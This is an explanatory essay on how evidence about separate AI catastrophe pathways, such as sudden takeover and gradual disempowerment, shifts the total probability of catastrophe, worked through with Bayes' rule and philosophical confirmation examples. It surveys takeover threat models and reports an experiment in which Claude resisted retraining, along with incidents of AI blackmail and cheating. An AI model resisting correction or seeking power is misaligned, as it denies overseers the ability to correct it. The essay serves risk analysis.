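# How evidence that moves individual AI catastrophe pathways changes the total probability of catastrophe

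## Pathways, totals and what it means for evidence to move them

Estimates of the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a list of pathways, which are specified ways AI could lead to a catastrophe, such as an AI system seizing control within days or a slow and eventually irreversible handover of decisions to machines. A disjunctive estimate combines the pathways into a total, written P(C), which is the probability that at least one of them occurs by a stated date. A single piece of evidence can make one pathway more likely and another less likely, which makes its effect on the total hard to see.

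The pace of AI progress is an example. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that risk scenarios usually involve humans losing control fairly suddenly, after a jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated betrayal by AI systems. It argues that incremental progress is dangerous too, because machines would eventually outcompete people in almost every social function, and the feedback mechanisms that now protect human influence would break down. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes much the same distinction, between "decisive" and "accumulative" risk.

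If AI progress turns out to be gradual, sudden takeover becomes less likely. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that slower growth in capabilities gives the world more time to see AI systems misbehave and to correct the problem. But gradual progress also leaves time for humans to slowly lose influence, which makes that pathway more likely. The total risk could therefore go up or down.

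The division between the two camps is not clean. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, lists Carlsmith among the writers who expect a sudden takeover. But Carlsmith plays down extremely rapid escalation, and his argument also covers many AI systems competing for power with one another and with people. Gradual progress would therefore lower his estimate less than that of someone who considers only an overnight coup.

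### The terms, in one set of numbers

The table sorts 1,000 equally probable futures by the pace of progress and by what happens to people. Its numbers, like those in all the worked examples, are illustrative.

| | Gradual progress | Abrupt jump | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Sudden takeover | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Slow loss of influence | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Both | 5 | 25 | 30 |
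| At least one | 90 | 80 | 170 |

An event is any set of these futures, and its probability is its share of the thousand. Sudden takeover occurs in 100 futures, so its pathway probability is 10%. The pathway probability of slow loss of influence is also 10%. A pathway probability counts every future in which that pathway occurs, whether or not others occur too. For example, the 100 takeover futures include 30 in which people also lose influence slowly.

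Those 30 futures are the overlap, 3%. Adding the two pathway probabilities counts them twice, so the total subtracts them once:

P(C) = 10% + 10% − 3% = 17%.

Overlap between pathways matters in practice. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) describes four ways AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humans and points out that they are not mutually exclusive. For example, an AI that had built up power gradually could at some point also find a way to make itself far more powerful.

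A conditional probability is the probability of one event among only those futures in which another event occurs. Of the 500 futures with gradual progress, 30 contain a sudden takeover, so the probability of takeover given gradual progress is 30/500, or 6%. Bayes' rule reaches the same figure from the other side. It starts from the likelihood, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. Here 30 of the 100 takeover futures have gradual progress, which makes the likelihood 30%, and

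P(takeover | gradual) = P(gradual | takeover) × P(takeover) / P(gradual) = 0.30 × 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.06.

The rule also implies that an observation raises the probability of a hypothesis when it is more likely under that hypothesis than overall. Gradual progress has a probability of 50% overall, 30% if a takeover occurs and 65% if the slow loss occurs, so observing it makes a takeover less likely and the slow loss more likely.

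A partition divides all possible outcomes into exclusive cases that together leave nothing out. Takeover alone (70 futures), slow loss alone (70), both (30) and neither (830) form one partition. Gradual progress and an abrupt jump form another. The law of total probability says that the probability of any event is the sum, over the cases of a partition, of each case's probability times the event's probability within that case. For the total,

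P(C) = 0.50 × 18% + 0.50 × 16% = 17%.

In this example, the news of gradual progress raises the total from 17% to 18%, even though takeover drops four points, from 10% to 6%, and the slow loss gains only three, from 10% to 13%. The total rises because the overlap also shrinks by two points, from 3% to 1%, which more than offsets the one-point net drop across the pathways. If the pathways were exclusive, meaning that at most one could occur, the same changes would lower the total from 20% to 19%. Whether the total rises or falls therefore depends on the change in the overlap as well as the changes in the pathways.

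### Confirming a pathway and making it probable

After the news, the slow loss of influence is more likely but still improbable, at 13%. When people say that evidence "confirms" a scenario, they don't distinguish between making it more likely and making it probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these two meanings. Under confirmation as firmness, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis is probable enough given that evidence, usually with one half as the threshold. Under confirmation as relevance, the evidence only has to raise the hypothesis's probability.

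Evidence can greatly raise the probability of a hypothesis and still leave it low, as with a positive test for a very rare disease. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has the disease and that the test comes out positive for 99% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. A positive result raises the probability of disease almost twentyfold, but only to about 2%, so the patient is very probably well. The probability that the patient is healthy falls from 99.9% to about 98%. Questions about how evidence moves a risk estimate concern relevance, which is about the change in probability. In this sense, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability and disconfirms it if it lowers that probability, however high or low the probability ends up.

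If an observation would raise the probability of a hypothesis, the absence of that observation must lower it. In the table, the total rises to 18% if progress is gradual and falls to 16% if it jumps abruptly, and the starting value of 17% is the average of the two. A forecaster who would raise the total in both cases has made a mistake, most likely by starting with too low a total.

### Anticorrelated pathways and opposite movements

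An observation can lower the probability of one pathway and raise that of another even if the two are not anticorrelated. Two pathways are correlated if the probability that both occur is larger than the product of their individual probabilities, and anticorrelated if it is smaller. To tell whether an observation moves them in opposite directions, we instead compare each pathway's probability after the observation with its probability before.

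The table shows that evidence can move the probabilities of two pathways apart even when the pathways are positively correlated. If the two pathways here were independent, both would occur in 10% × 10%, or 1%, of futures, but in the table both occur in 3%. Learning that progress is gradual still moves their probabilities apart, because progress is gradual in 60 of the 70 futures with slow loss alone but in only 25 of the 70 with takeover alone.

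Evidence specific to one pathway can have this effect only if it separates the two pathways in a similar way. Suppose instead that a test result bears only on sudden takeover and halves its probability to 5%. The slow loss occurs in 30% of takeover futures and in about 7.8% of the rest, so its probability becomes 0.30 × 5% + 0.078 × 95%, or roughly 8.9%. Both probabilities fall, takeover's by five percentage points and the slow loss's by a little over one, so the gap between them widens.

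Conversely, a single observation can raise the probability of two mutually exclusive pathways, even though they are as negatively correlated as two events can be. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient has an infection of unknown origin, and antibiotics fail. The failure counts against bacteria and so supports each of several viral diagnoses, even though those diagnoses compete. Suppose the starting probabilities are 60% for bacteria and 20% for each of two viruses, and antibiotics fail one time in three if the cause is bacterial and always if it is viral. After the failure, each of the three hypotheses has a probability of one third. Each virus has gained about 13 percentage points, all from bacteria.

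In an AI estimate, no catastrophe corresponds to the bacteria. Two mutually exclusive pathways might each start at 10%, leaving 80% for no catastrophe. An observation twice as likely under either pathway as under no catastrophe would raise both pathways to 16.7%.

It seems odd that evidence could confirm two mutually exclusive hypotheses, perhaps because we take "confirm" in the firmness sense, as making a hypothesis more likely than not. Evidence can never confirm both in that sense, since their probabilities cannot both exceed one half. In the relevance sense, confirming a hypothesis only means raising its probability, so evidence can confirm both as long as some third case loses the probability they gain.

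### Many pathways, or many conditions

Two styles of argument about AI risk lead people to very different total probabilities of catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes them by how many of its conditions a disaster requires. In a conjunctive model, several conditions must all hold, so the disaster can be no more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

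Carlsmith's argument is the standard conjunctive example. He estimates six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

- By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
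- Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity (40%).
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Each figure is conditional on the premises before it, so the multiplication does not assume that the premises are independent. Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

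In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts as So8res, argues instead that many things must go right for humanity to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The state of the world must leave room for a good deployment, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and the organisations that build AGI must work well enough internally to use the solution. Each of these requirements breaks down into narrower ones. Soares argues that failure at almost any point means ruin, and he puts the probability of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%.

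Multiplying the probabilities of the requirements makes survival look too unlikely, because the requirements are correlated. Soares grants that a world competent enough to meet one requirement is more likely to meet the others. If three requirements each have a 50% chance of being met, the probability of ruin is 87.5% when they are independent, but only 50% when they are all met or all missed together. Soares's confidence therefore rests less on the number of requirements than on his low opinion of humanity's general competence. He says as much when he names a rapid rise in competence about AGI as the thing that would overturn his view.

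The two forms can be nested. The Forum page gives the example of a disaster that occurs if conditions 1 and 2 both hold, or if condition 3 does. Carlsmith's six premises describe one pathway in detail. He treats his result as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for variants in which one of the premises fails. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking. His 5% can be one of several pathway probabilities in a disjunctive total.

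### Why the total needs a date and a definition

Carlsmith says that his estimates are for 2070 specifically and that a later date would raise them. Soares's estimate covers our lifetimes and excludes disasters from deliberate misuse. Part of the gap between 5% and 90% therefore exists because the two are estimating different things, though surely not most of it.

The definition of catastrophe matters at least as much. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that the event, deployment context and time span be defined before anyone assigns a probability. They count three permanent endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. The third could happen without an acute disaster, so they split the total into two exclusive branches, endpoints that come with a civilisation-scale catastrophe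 and endpoints that come without one. If such a catastrophe has a probability of 10% and leads to a permanent endpoint 40% of the time, the first branch contributes 4%. If the second branch has a probability of 5%, the total is 9%, but an estimate that omits this branch treats its probability as zero and gives a total of only 4%.

This choice can reverse the answer to the question about gradual progress. In the table of 1,000 futures, news of gradual progress lowers the total from 10% to 6% if only sudden takeover counts as a catastrophe, but raises it from 17% to 18% if the slow loss of influence counts too. An early cut-off date can have the same effect as a narrow definition. If every takeover in the table would happen before 2040 and every slow loss would become permanent only later, the news lowers the total for 2040 and raises the total for 2100. Two forecasters could therefore agree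 about all 1,000 futures and still report opposite changes in risk because they used different definitions or dates.

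## Proofs: the exact condition for the total to rise, fall or stay the same

The arithmetic behind the thousand futures works for any set of numbers. Before an observation E, the total for two pathways A and B is

P(C) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Conditional probabilities add up by the same rules as unconditional ones, so after the observation the total is

P(C | E) = P(A | E) + P(B | E) − P(A and B | E).

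Subtracting the old total from the new one gives

change in total = change in A + change in B − change in overlap.

The total probability of catastrophe rises if the changes in the two pathways' probabilities add up to more than the change in the probability that both occur. It falls if they add up to less, and stays the same if they add up to the same amount. This holds however the pathways depend on each other.

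Evidence can raise the probability of a pathway and still lower the total probability of catastrophe, even though the pathway cannot occur without a catastrophe. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed that evidence confirming a hypothesis also confirms anything the hypothesis implies. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, find this rule plausible for confirmation as firmness, where confirming a hypothesis means making its probability high. For example, if the slow loss of influence has a probability of 80%, the total is at least 80%. For confirmation as relevance, where confirming a hypothesis means raising its probability, the rule fails if the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis but lowers, by a larger amount, the probability that the consequence is true and the hypothesis false.

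A catastrophe without B is A occurring alone, so the identity can also be written as

change in total = change in B + change in A alone.

In the table of 1,000 futures, news of gradual progress raises the probability of a slow loss of influence from 10% to 13% and lowers the probability of takeover without that loss from 7% to 5%, so the total rises by one point. With more pathways, the total is the probability of the first, plus the probability of the second without the first, plus the probability of the third without either, and so on. These cases are mutually exclusive, so the change in the total is the sum of their changes.

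### Averaging the likelihoods

A forecaster can use the addition identity only if they already know each pathway's probability after the observation. It is often easier to start from likelihoods, such as how probable gradual progress would be if a sudden takeover, a slow loss of influence, or neither were coming. By Bayes' rule, the total rises exactly when the observation E is more likely given a catastrophe C than it is overall. P(E) is a weighted average of P(E | C) and P(E | no catastrophe), so it lies between them. The total therefore rises exactly when P(E | C) is above P(E | no catastrophe).

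The likelihood given a catastrophe depends on which catastrophe it is. For exclusive pathways, the probability that the observation and a catastrophe both occur is P(A) × P(E | A) + P(B) × P(E | B). Dividing by P(C) gives

P(E | C) = [P(A) / P(C)] × P(E | A) + [P(B) / P(C)] × P(E | B).

This is the average likelihood across the pathways, with each pathway weighted by its prior share of the total. **The total rises if this average is above the likelihood given no catastrophe, falls if it is below, and stays the same if they are equal.**

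For exclusive pathways this test is equivalent to the addition identity. The overlap is zero both before and after the observation, so the change in the total is the sum of the changes in the pathways. By Bayes' theorem, A changes by P(A) × [P(E | A) − P(E)] / P(E), and B changes in the same way. Adding the two and writing out P(E) gives

change in total = P(C) × P(no catastrophe) × [P(E | C) − P(E | no catastrophe)] / P(E).

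Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so the sign depends only on the difference between the two likelihoods.

When pathways A and B overlap, we first split them into A alone, B alone and both. In the table of 1,000 futures, 90 of the 170 catastrophic futures (53%) have gradual progress, compared with 410 of the 830 futures without a catastrophe (49%). Because gradual progress is more likely in the catastrophic futures, evidence of it must raise the total probability of catastrophe, which goes from 17% to 18%.

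### One piece of news, three totals

Suppose that sudden takeover has a prior probability of 6%, slow loss of influence 4%, and no catastrophe 90%, and that the two pathways are exclusive. Gradual progress has a likelihood of 0.3 if a takeover is coming and 0.9 if the slow loss is. Takeover makes up 60% of the prior total and the slow loss 40%, so the weighted average is

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54.

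The table gives the result for three possible likelihoods of gradual progress given no catastrophe. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Likelihood given no catastrophe | Takeover (was 6%) | Slow loss (was 4%) | Total (was 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.0% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.54 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 0.45 | 3.9% | 7.8% | 11.8% |

The top row comes from multiplying each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.018 for takeover, 0.036 for the slow loss and 0.540 for no catastrophe. These products sum to 0.594. Dividing the two catastrophe figures by 0.594 gives 3.0% for takeover and 6.1% for the slow loss.

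The probability of takeover falls and that of the slow loss rises in every row, but the total falls in one row, stays the same in another and rises in the last. The slow loss also ends up twice as likely as takeover in every row, because that ratio depends only on the two pathways' priors and likelihoods. So how well the news distinguishes the two pathways doesn't determine how the total changes. The change also depends on how likely the news was if no catastrophe happens.

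With these priors and pathway likelihoods, the probability of takeover falls and that of the slow loss rises whenever the likelihood of the evidence given no catastrophe is between about 0.27 and 0.94. The total probability of catastrophe rises to almost 18% near the bottom of that range and falls to almost 6% near the top. An argument that shows only whether each pathway becomes more or less likely is compatible with any total between these two.

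The weights also affect whether the total rises or falls. The unweighted average of 0.3 and 0.9 is 0.60, which would wrongly imply no change in the top row, where the total falls. Suppose a second forecaster also starts at 10% and accepts every likelihood in the top row, but gives takeover 4% and the slow loss 6%. This forecaster's weighted average is 0.66, so the same evidence that lowers the first forecaster's total raises the second's to 10.9%.

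For exclusive pathways, the change in the total is the sum of the changes in percentage points, so comparing proportional changes can also mislead. Hájek and Joyce list several measures of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, some based on ratios and others on differences. In the top row, takeover loses about half its probability and the slow loss gains about half of its own, so the proportional changes look nearly equal in size. But because takeover started larger, it loses 3.0 percentage points while the slow loss gains 2.1.

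### When both results look like bad news

The forecaster in the top row can also work out what to think if progress turns out not to be gradual. The likelihoods of that result are 0.7 given a takeover, 0.1 given the slow loss and 0.4 given no catastrophe. The total becomes

(0.06 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.1) / (0.06 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.4) = 0.046 / 0.406 = 11.3%.

Gradual progress has a probability of 0.594, and its absence 0.406. The average of the two possible totals, weighted by these probabilities, is where the forecaster started:

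0.594 × 9.1% + 0.406 × 11.3% = 10%.

This always happens, because the law of total probability gives

P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E).

An observation and its absence cannot both raise the total, because the two resulting totals must average to the starting total. Yudkowsky (2007) named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The rule also limits the size of the changes, as the Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out. A small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

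Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. An evil life counted as proof of the accused's guilt, but so did a good one, because witches were thought to try to appear virtuous. Fear and calm in prison both counted as proof too. Anyone following a single trial hears only one half of each argument, which makes the contradiction hard to notice.

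Some people think AI safety researchers argue this way. *Claude Fights Back*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes an experiment in which Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, resisted attempts to retrain it. Critics complained that either result would have caused alarm, because a model that resists attempts to turn it evil can fight humans, and one that gives in is easily turned evil. Alexander's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* reports this complaint and answers it.

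The two results bear on different pathways to catastrophe, one through an AI that humans cannot correct and the other through an AI that someone has retrained to do harm. Suppose these pathways are mutually exclusive, with probabilities of 6% and 4%, and that giving in has the likelihoods from the top row: 0.3 given the uncorrectable AI, 0.9 given the retrained one and 0.6 given no catastrophe.

| | Uncorrectable AI | AI retrained for harm | Total |
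|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| The model gives in | 3.0% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| The model resists | 10.3% | 1.0% | 11.3% |

Each result raises the probability of one pathway, so a researcher can find something to worry about either way without being inconsistent. But only resistance raises the total probability of catastrophe. With other likelihoods, giving in could raise the total instead, or neither result might change it. The critics would be right about anyone who raised the total whichever result occurred.

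It is easy to do this by accident. A commentator might discuss only the risk from retraining after the model gives in, which rises from 4% to 6.1%, and only the risk from uncorrectable AI after it resists, which rises from 6% to 10.3%. Conservation of expected evidence applies only to a fixed proposition, and the commentator would have switched from one risk to another without noticing.

Alexander first replied to the critics by linking to a 2015 wiki entry on why AIs should let humans change their values, to show that the worry predated the experiment. I think this answers only half the complaint, since it shows that resistance would have counted as bad news but not that giving in would have counted as good news. His fuller argument supplies the other half. He says the result rules out the best possible world, in which AIs don't even resist retraining, so giving in would have been evidence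 for that world. He adds that he never found that world plausible. If so, the experiment should have raised his estimate of the risk only slightly, while the opposite result should have lowered it a lot.

### Can reassuring evidence count for little?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It objects that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly behaviour by AI models as weak evidence, because companies trained the models to act friendly, but count incidents of blackmail and cheating as support for their theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the argument because they write for Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

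Treating the two kinds of behaviour so differently can be consistent. Suppose that the total starts at 10%, and that the chance of an alarming incident in a given period is 10% if a catastrophe is coming and 2% if not. An incident then raises the total to about 36%, while a quiet period lowers it only to 9.3%. The drop is small because a quiet period was very likely either way. But there must be some drop if incidents are informative, because if quiet periods were equally likely whether or not a catastrophe was coming, incidents would be too.

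Small amounts of reassurance can also add up. If the periods are independent once we know whether a catastrophe is coming, ten quiet ones lower the total probability from 10% to about 4.5%. Barnett and colleagues use a similar argument when they point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch a model plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that the periods are far from independent. If the same training makes a model act friendly in all ten periods whatever its goals, the tenth adds little evidence to the first. The disagreement is therefore about how much new information each friendly conversation contains, which conservation of expected evidence cannot settle.

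Barnett and colleagues also argue that the incidents look human rather than alien, and so fit a theory of human-like drives better. This is the right kind of objection, because it compares how likely the same behaviour is under two theories. Their broader claim, that the doom theory is compatible with any observation, doesn't by itself show a mistake in the probabilities, because a theory can allow every observation and still make some much more likely than others.

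A forecaster may notice that nearly every piece of AI news pushes the total up. *Understanding Eliezer’s “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”* (2022) concludes that someone who expects almost any new fact to raise an estimate should raise it now. A commenter on the post adds that many small rises are fine if they would be balanced by rare, much larger falls. A forecaster in this position should be able to name the rare good news that would cause a large fall.

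### What the pathway probabilities settle on their own

Many published estimates give a probability for each pathway and leave out the overlap. The total is then uncertain, but only within limits. As in any disjunctive model, it is at least as large as the largest pathway probability. It is at most the sum of the pathway probabilities, because the overlap cannot be negative, and it can never exceed 100%. For two pathways,

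max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(C) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)).

These limits are the Fréchet bounds. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) credits Fréchet's *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935) with proving that no narrower limits are possible without information about how the events depend on each other. The total is at the lower limit when the less likely pathway occurs only in futures where the more likely one does too. If the pathways' probabilities sum to less than 100%, the total is at the upper limit when the pathways never occur together.

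The bounds alone sometimes show whether the total rises or falls. Suppose that takeover and the slow loss start at 6% and 4%, and that we don't assume they are mutually exclusive. The total is then between 6% and 10%. If an observation moves them to 3% and 12%, the new total is between 12% and 15%. The lowest possible new total is above the highest possible old one, so the total must rise, by between two and nine percentage points.

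If the observation moves them to 3% and 7% instead, the new total is between 7% and 10%, which overlaps with the old range. Takeover has lost three points and the slow loss has gained three, so by the addition identity the total moves by exactly as much as the overlap does, in the opposite direction. Any of these could happen:

| Overlap before | Overlap after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
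| 1% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 3% | 0% | 7% | 10% |

The total must rise if the largest pathway probability after the evidence exceeds the sum of all the pathway probabilities before it. The total must fall if the sum afterwards is below the largest pathway probability beforehand. Between those two cases, the pathway probabilities alone don't determine the direction of the change.

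This test gets weaker as the number of pathways grows. With ten pathways at 2% each, the total could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, so the probability of a single pathway would have to exceed 20% before the bounds guaranteed a rise. Most news about AI will not move one pathway's probability that far.

Ferson and colleagues give narrower bounds for when an analyst knows only whether two events are positively or negatively dependent. Both sets of bounds use the total under independence. For 6% and 4% that is 9.76%, so the total is between 6% and 9.76% if the dependence is positive, and between 9.76% and 10% if it is negative. For 3% and 7% the two ranges meet at 9.79%.

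If the pathways are negatively dependent both before and after the move to 3% and 7%, the total can rise or fall by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. If they are positively dependent both times, the total could fall by almost three points or rise by almost four. So for rare pathways, not knowing the overlap matters much more when the pathways tend to occur together.

### Pathways that are independent before and after

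If two pathways are independent, the probability of avoiding both is the product of the probabilities of avoiding each one, so

P(C) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)).

If the pathways are independent both before and after an observation, the total falls exactly when the product of their probabilities of not happening rises. When the pathways' probabilities change from 6% and 4% to 3% and 7%, this product falls from 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.9024 to 0.97 × 0.93 = 0.9021, so the total rises slightly, from 9.76% to 9.79%. The total would stay the same if the probability of the slow loss rose only to 6.97%. With exclusive pathways, that figure would be 7%, so the choice of assumption makes little difference for small probabilities.

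When the probabilities are large, the rise needed to offset a fall can differ noticeably in size from the fall. Suppose two independent pathways start at 60% and 40%, for a total of 76%, and the first falls to 30%. The second only has to rise to about 66% to keep the total the same, so a gain of 26 points offsets a loss of 30. A pathway adds to the total only in futures where the other doesn't occur. When the first pathway becomes less likely, there are more such futures, so each point the second gains adds more to the total.

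Ferson and colleagues warn risk analysts against assuming independence automatically. Here the pathways have to be independent both before and after the observation, and an observation can easily make them dependent. Independent pathways do stay independent if the observation consists of two separate reports, one whose likelihood depends only on whether A occurs and one whose likelihood depends only on whether B does. The likelihood of the pair is then a product of one factor for A and one for B. Multiplying it by the independent priors gives another such product, so the pathways remain independent.

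For example, suppose one report is half as likely if a takeover is coming as if one isn't, and another is twice as likely if the slow loss is coming as if it isn't. Together they lower the probability of takeover from 6% to 3.1% and raise the probability of the slow loss from 4% to 7.7%. The probability of avoiding both falls from 90.2% to 89.5%, so the total rises from 9.8% to 10.5%.

A single warning about both pathways can have a very different effect. Suppose that an alarm goes off if, and only if, at least one of the two is coming. Once it goes off, a catastrophe is certain, and the probability is 61% for takeover and 41% for the slow loss. Someone who still treated the pathways as independent would calculate a total of only 77%, because they would assume that both occur in 25% of the futures where the alarm goes off, when both occur in only 2.5%.

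## Constructed cases: both pathways rise and the total falls

Evidence can make each of two pathways more likely and still lower the total probability of catastrophe. By the addition identity, this happens when the probability that both pathways occur rises by more than the combined increase in their individual probabilities. Philosophers found this pattern while studying confirmation in general, so their examples are about chess players and pneumonia.

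### Ten chess players

In *Confirmation and Relevance*, Salmon takes the simplest example from Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Ten people play in a chess tournament in New York, and each is equally likely to win.

| | Local players | Out-of-towners |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

Five players are out-of-towners and five are seniors, so each description has a 0.5 probability of fitting the winner. Three players fit both descriptions, so seven fit at least one, and the probability that the winner is among those seven is 0.7.

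Now suppose we learn that a woman won. Three of the five women are out-of-towners, and the same three are seniors, so both probabilities rise to 0.6. The other two are local juniors, who fit neither description, so the probability that the winner fits at least one falls to 0.6.

| | Before | A woman won | A man won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-towner | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Senior | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
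| Both | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Either | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The two descriptions gain 0.1 each, but the overlap gains 0.3, so the total loses 0.1.

Learning instead that a man won lowers each probability to 0.4, because two of the five men are out-of-towners and two are seniors. It raises the total to 0.8, because no man is both, so four of the five fit at least one description. The changes reverse because of conservation of expected evidence: if an observation moves a probability one way, its absence must move it the other way.

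Salmon also uses the same ten players to show that two pieces of evidence can each raise a probability alone but lower it together. The probability that a man wins, which can stand for a catastrophe here, is 0.5. It rises to 0.6 if we learn only that the winner is local or only that the winner is a junior. If we learn both, it falls to one third, because two of the three local juniors are women.

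### A patient with two kinds of pneumonia

Salmon also gives a medical version. A superficial diagnosis makes it almost certain that a patient, Jones, has pneumonia, but doesn't show whether it is bacterial or viral. People rarely have both. Jones then takes a test designed to detect the double infection, and it comes back positive.

| | Before the test | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial pneumonia | 50% | 90% |
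| Viral pneumonia | 50% | 90% |
| Both | 2% | 89% |
| Either | 98% | 91% |

Each kind of pneumonia has become much more likely, but pneumonia itself has become less likely. Before the test, there was a 96% chance that Jones had exactly one kind. Now he probably has both, with a 9% chance of neither and a 2% chance of exactly one.

Salmon's example proves that the pattern is possible, but it depends on peculiar evidence. For his numbers to hold, a positive result must be over 200 times as likely in a patient with no pneumonia as in a patient with exactly one kind. Salmon gets this ratio by assuming that false positives occur mostly in people with neither kind. If false positives were equally common in people with one kind and people with none, a positive result would raise the probability of pneumonia.

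### The special consequence condition

Under Hempel's special consequence condition, evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for whatever the hypothesis implies. The tournament is a counterexample if confirmation means an increase in probability. "An out-of-towner wins" implies "an out-of-towner or a senior wins", but the news that a woman won raises the probability of the first statement and lowers that of the second. The news also raises the probability of "a senior wins", which implies the same consequence. The condition therefore fails even when the evidence supports both ways the consequence could be true.

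Carnap thought Hempel had confused raising a probability with making it high. Huber (2007), in *Hempel's Logic of Confirmation*, reads Hempel more charitably and argues that he meant something like high probability in this rule all along. On that reading, the example of the chess players is not an objection to Hempel.

The rule that evidence for a hypothesis also supports what the hypothesis implies can fail by a wide margin. In *When Confirmation Transmits*, Yablo and Fitelson construct a case in which evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to 50% but lowers the probability of something it implies from about 99% to 50%. They also give an exact test for when the support carries over. For AI pathways, the total probability of catastrophe rises if and only if the evidence raises the probability of a takeover by more than it raises the probability of "either there is no catastrophe,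 or there is a takeover".

In the tournament, the matching statement is "either the winner is neither an out-of-towner nor a senior, or the winner is an out-of-towner", which excludes only the two local seniors. Both are men, so the news that a woman won raises the statement's probability from 0.8 to 1. The probability of "out-of-towner" rises by only 0.1, so the total falls by the difference, 0.1. The news is stronger evidence about what kind of winner to expect, if the winner fits either description, than about whether the winner fits one at all.

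### What else the evidence must confirm

Evidence that makes each of two hypotheses more likely often doesn't make it more likely that both are true. Learning that a drawn card is red makes hearts and diamonds each more likely, but the card still cannot be both. However, *A New Condition for Agglomeration in Bayesian Confirmation* (Koscholke, 2024) proves that if evidence raises the probabilities of A and B but lowers the probability of "A or B", it must raise the probability of "A and B".

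The proof uses the addition identity. If the total falls, the overlap must have risen by more than the combined increases in A and B, both of which are positive.

Koscholke points out that lowering the probability of "A or B" is the same as raising the probability of "neither A nor B", so the evidence confirms both that the two hypotheses are true and that they are both false. He imagines a researcher telling Jones that his results make each kind of pneumonia more likely, as well as the double infection and having no pneumonia at all. Jones asks whether something is wrong with the lab. Koscholke finds it hard to see why the condition should work and hopes that other philosophers can explain it.

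The outcomes split into four exclusive cases: A alone, B alone, both and neither. The total is the probability of A plus the probability of B alone, so if A rises and the total falls, B alone must fall. Since B also rises, A alone must fall by the same reasoning. Probability therefore moves from the two cases in which exactly one hypothesis is true to "both" and "neither", which gain together as the two viral diagnoses did when antibiotics failed.

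### How often the pattern occurs

Koscholke estimated how common this pattern is by generating 10 million random probability functions, each assigning probabilities to the eight combinations of A, B and the evidence being true or false. The evidence raised the probability of both A and B but lowered that of "A or B" in about 2.5% of all the functions, and in about 10% of those where it raised both.

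Koscholke accepts that the pattern is uncommon but denies that rarity makes it unimportant. He compares it with Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each of two groups vanishes or reverses when the groups are pooled. Simpson's paradox occurred in only about 0.83% of the functions in his simulation, yet statisticians take it seriously. The comparison is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the pattern as a curiosity, but it doesn't show how often forecasters should expect it.

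The 10% figure depends on how the functions were generated, so it is not the chance that the total falls when news about AI makes two pathways more likely. For example, *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) reports that Simpson's paradox occurs about 1.66% of the time when all probability functions are equally likely to be drawn. The frequency is about 2.67% under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that favours more extreme probabilities, but neither choice describes how risks arise in the world.

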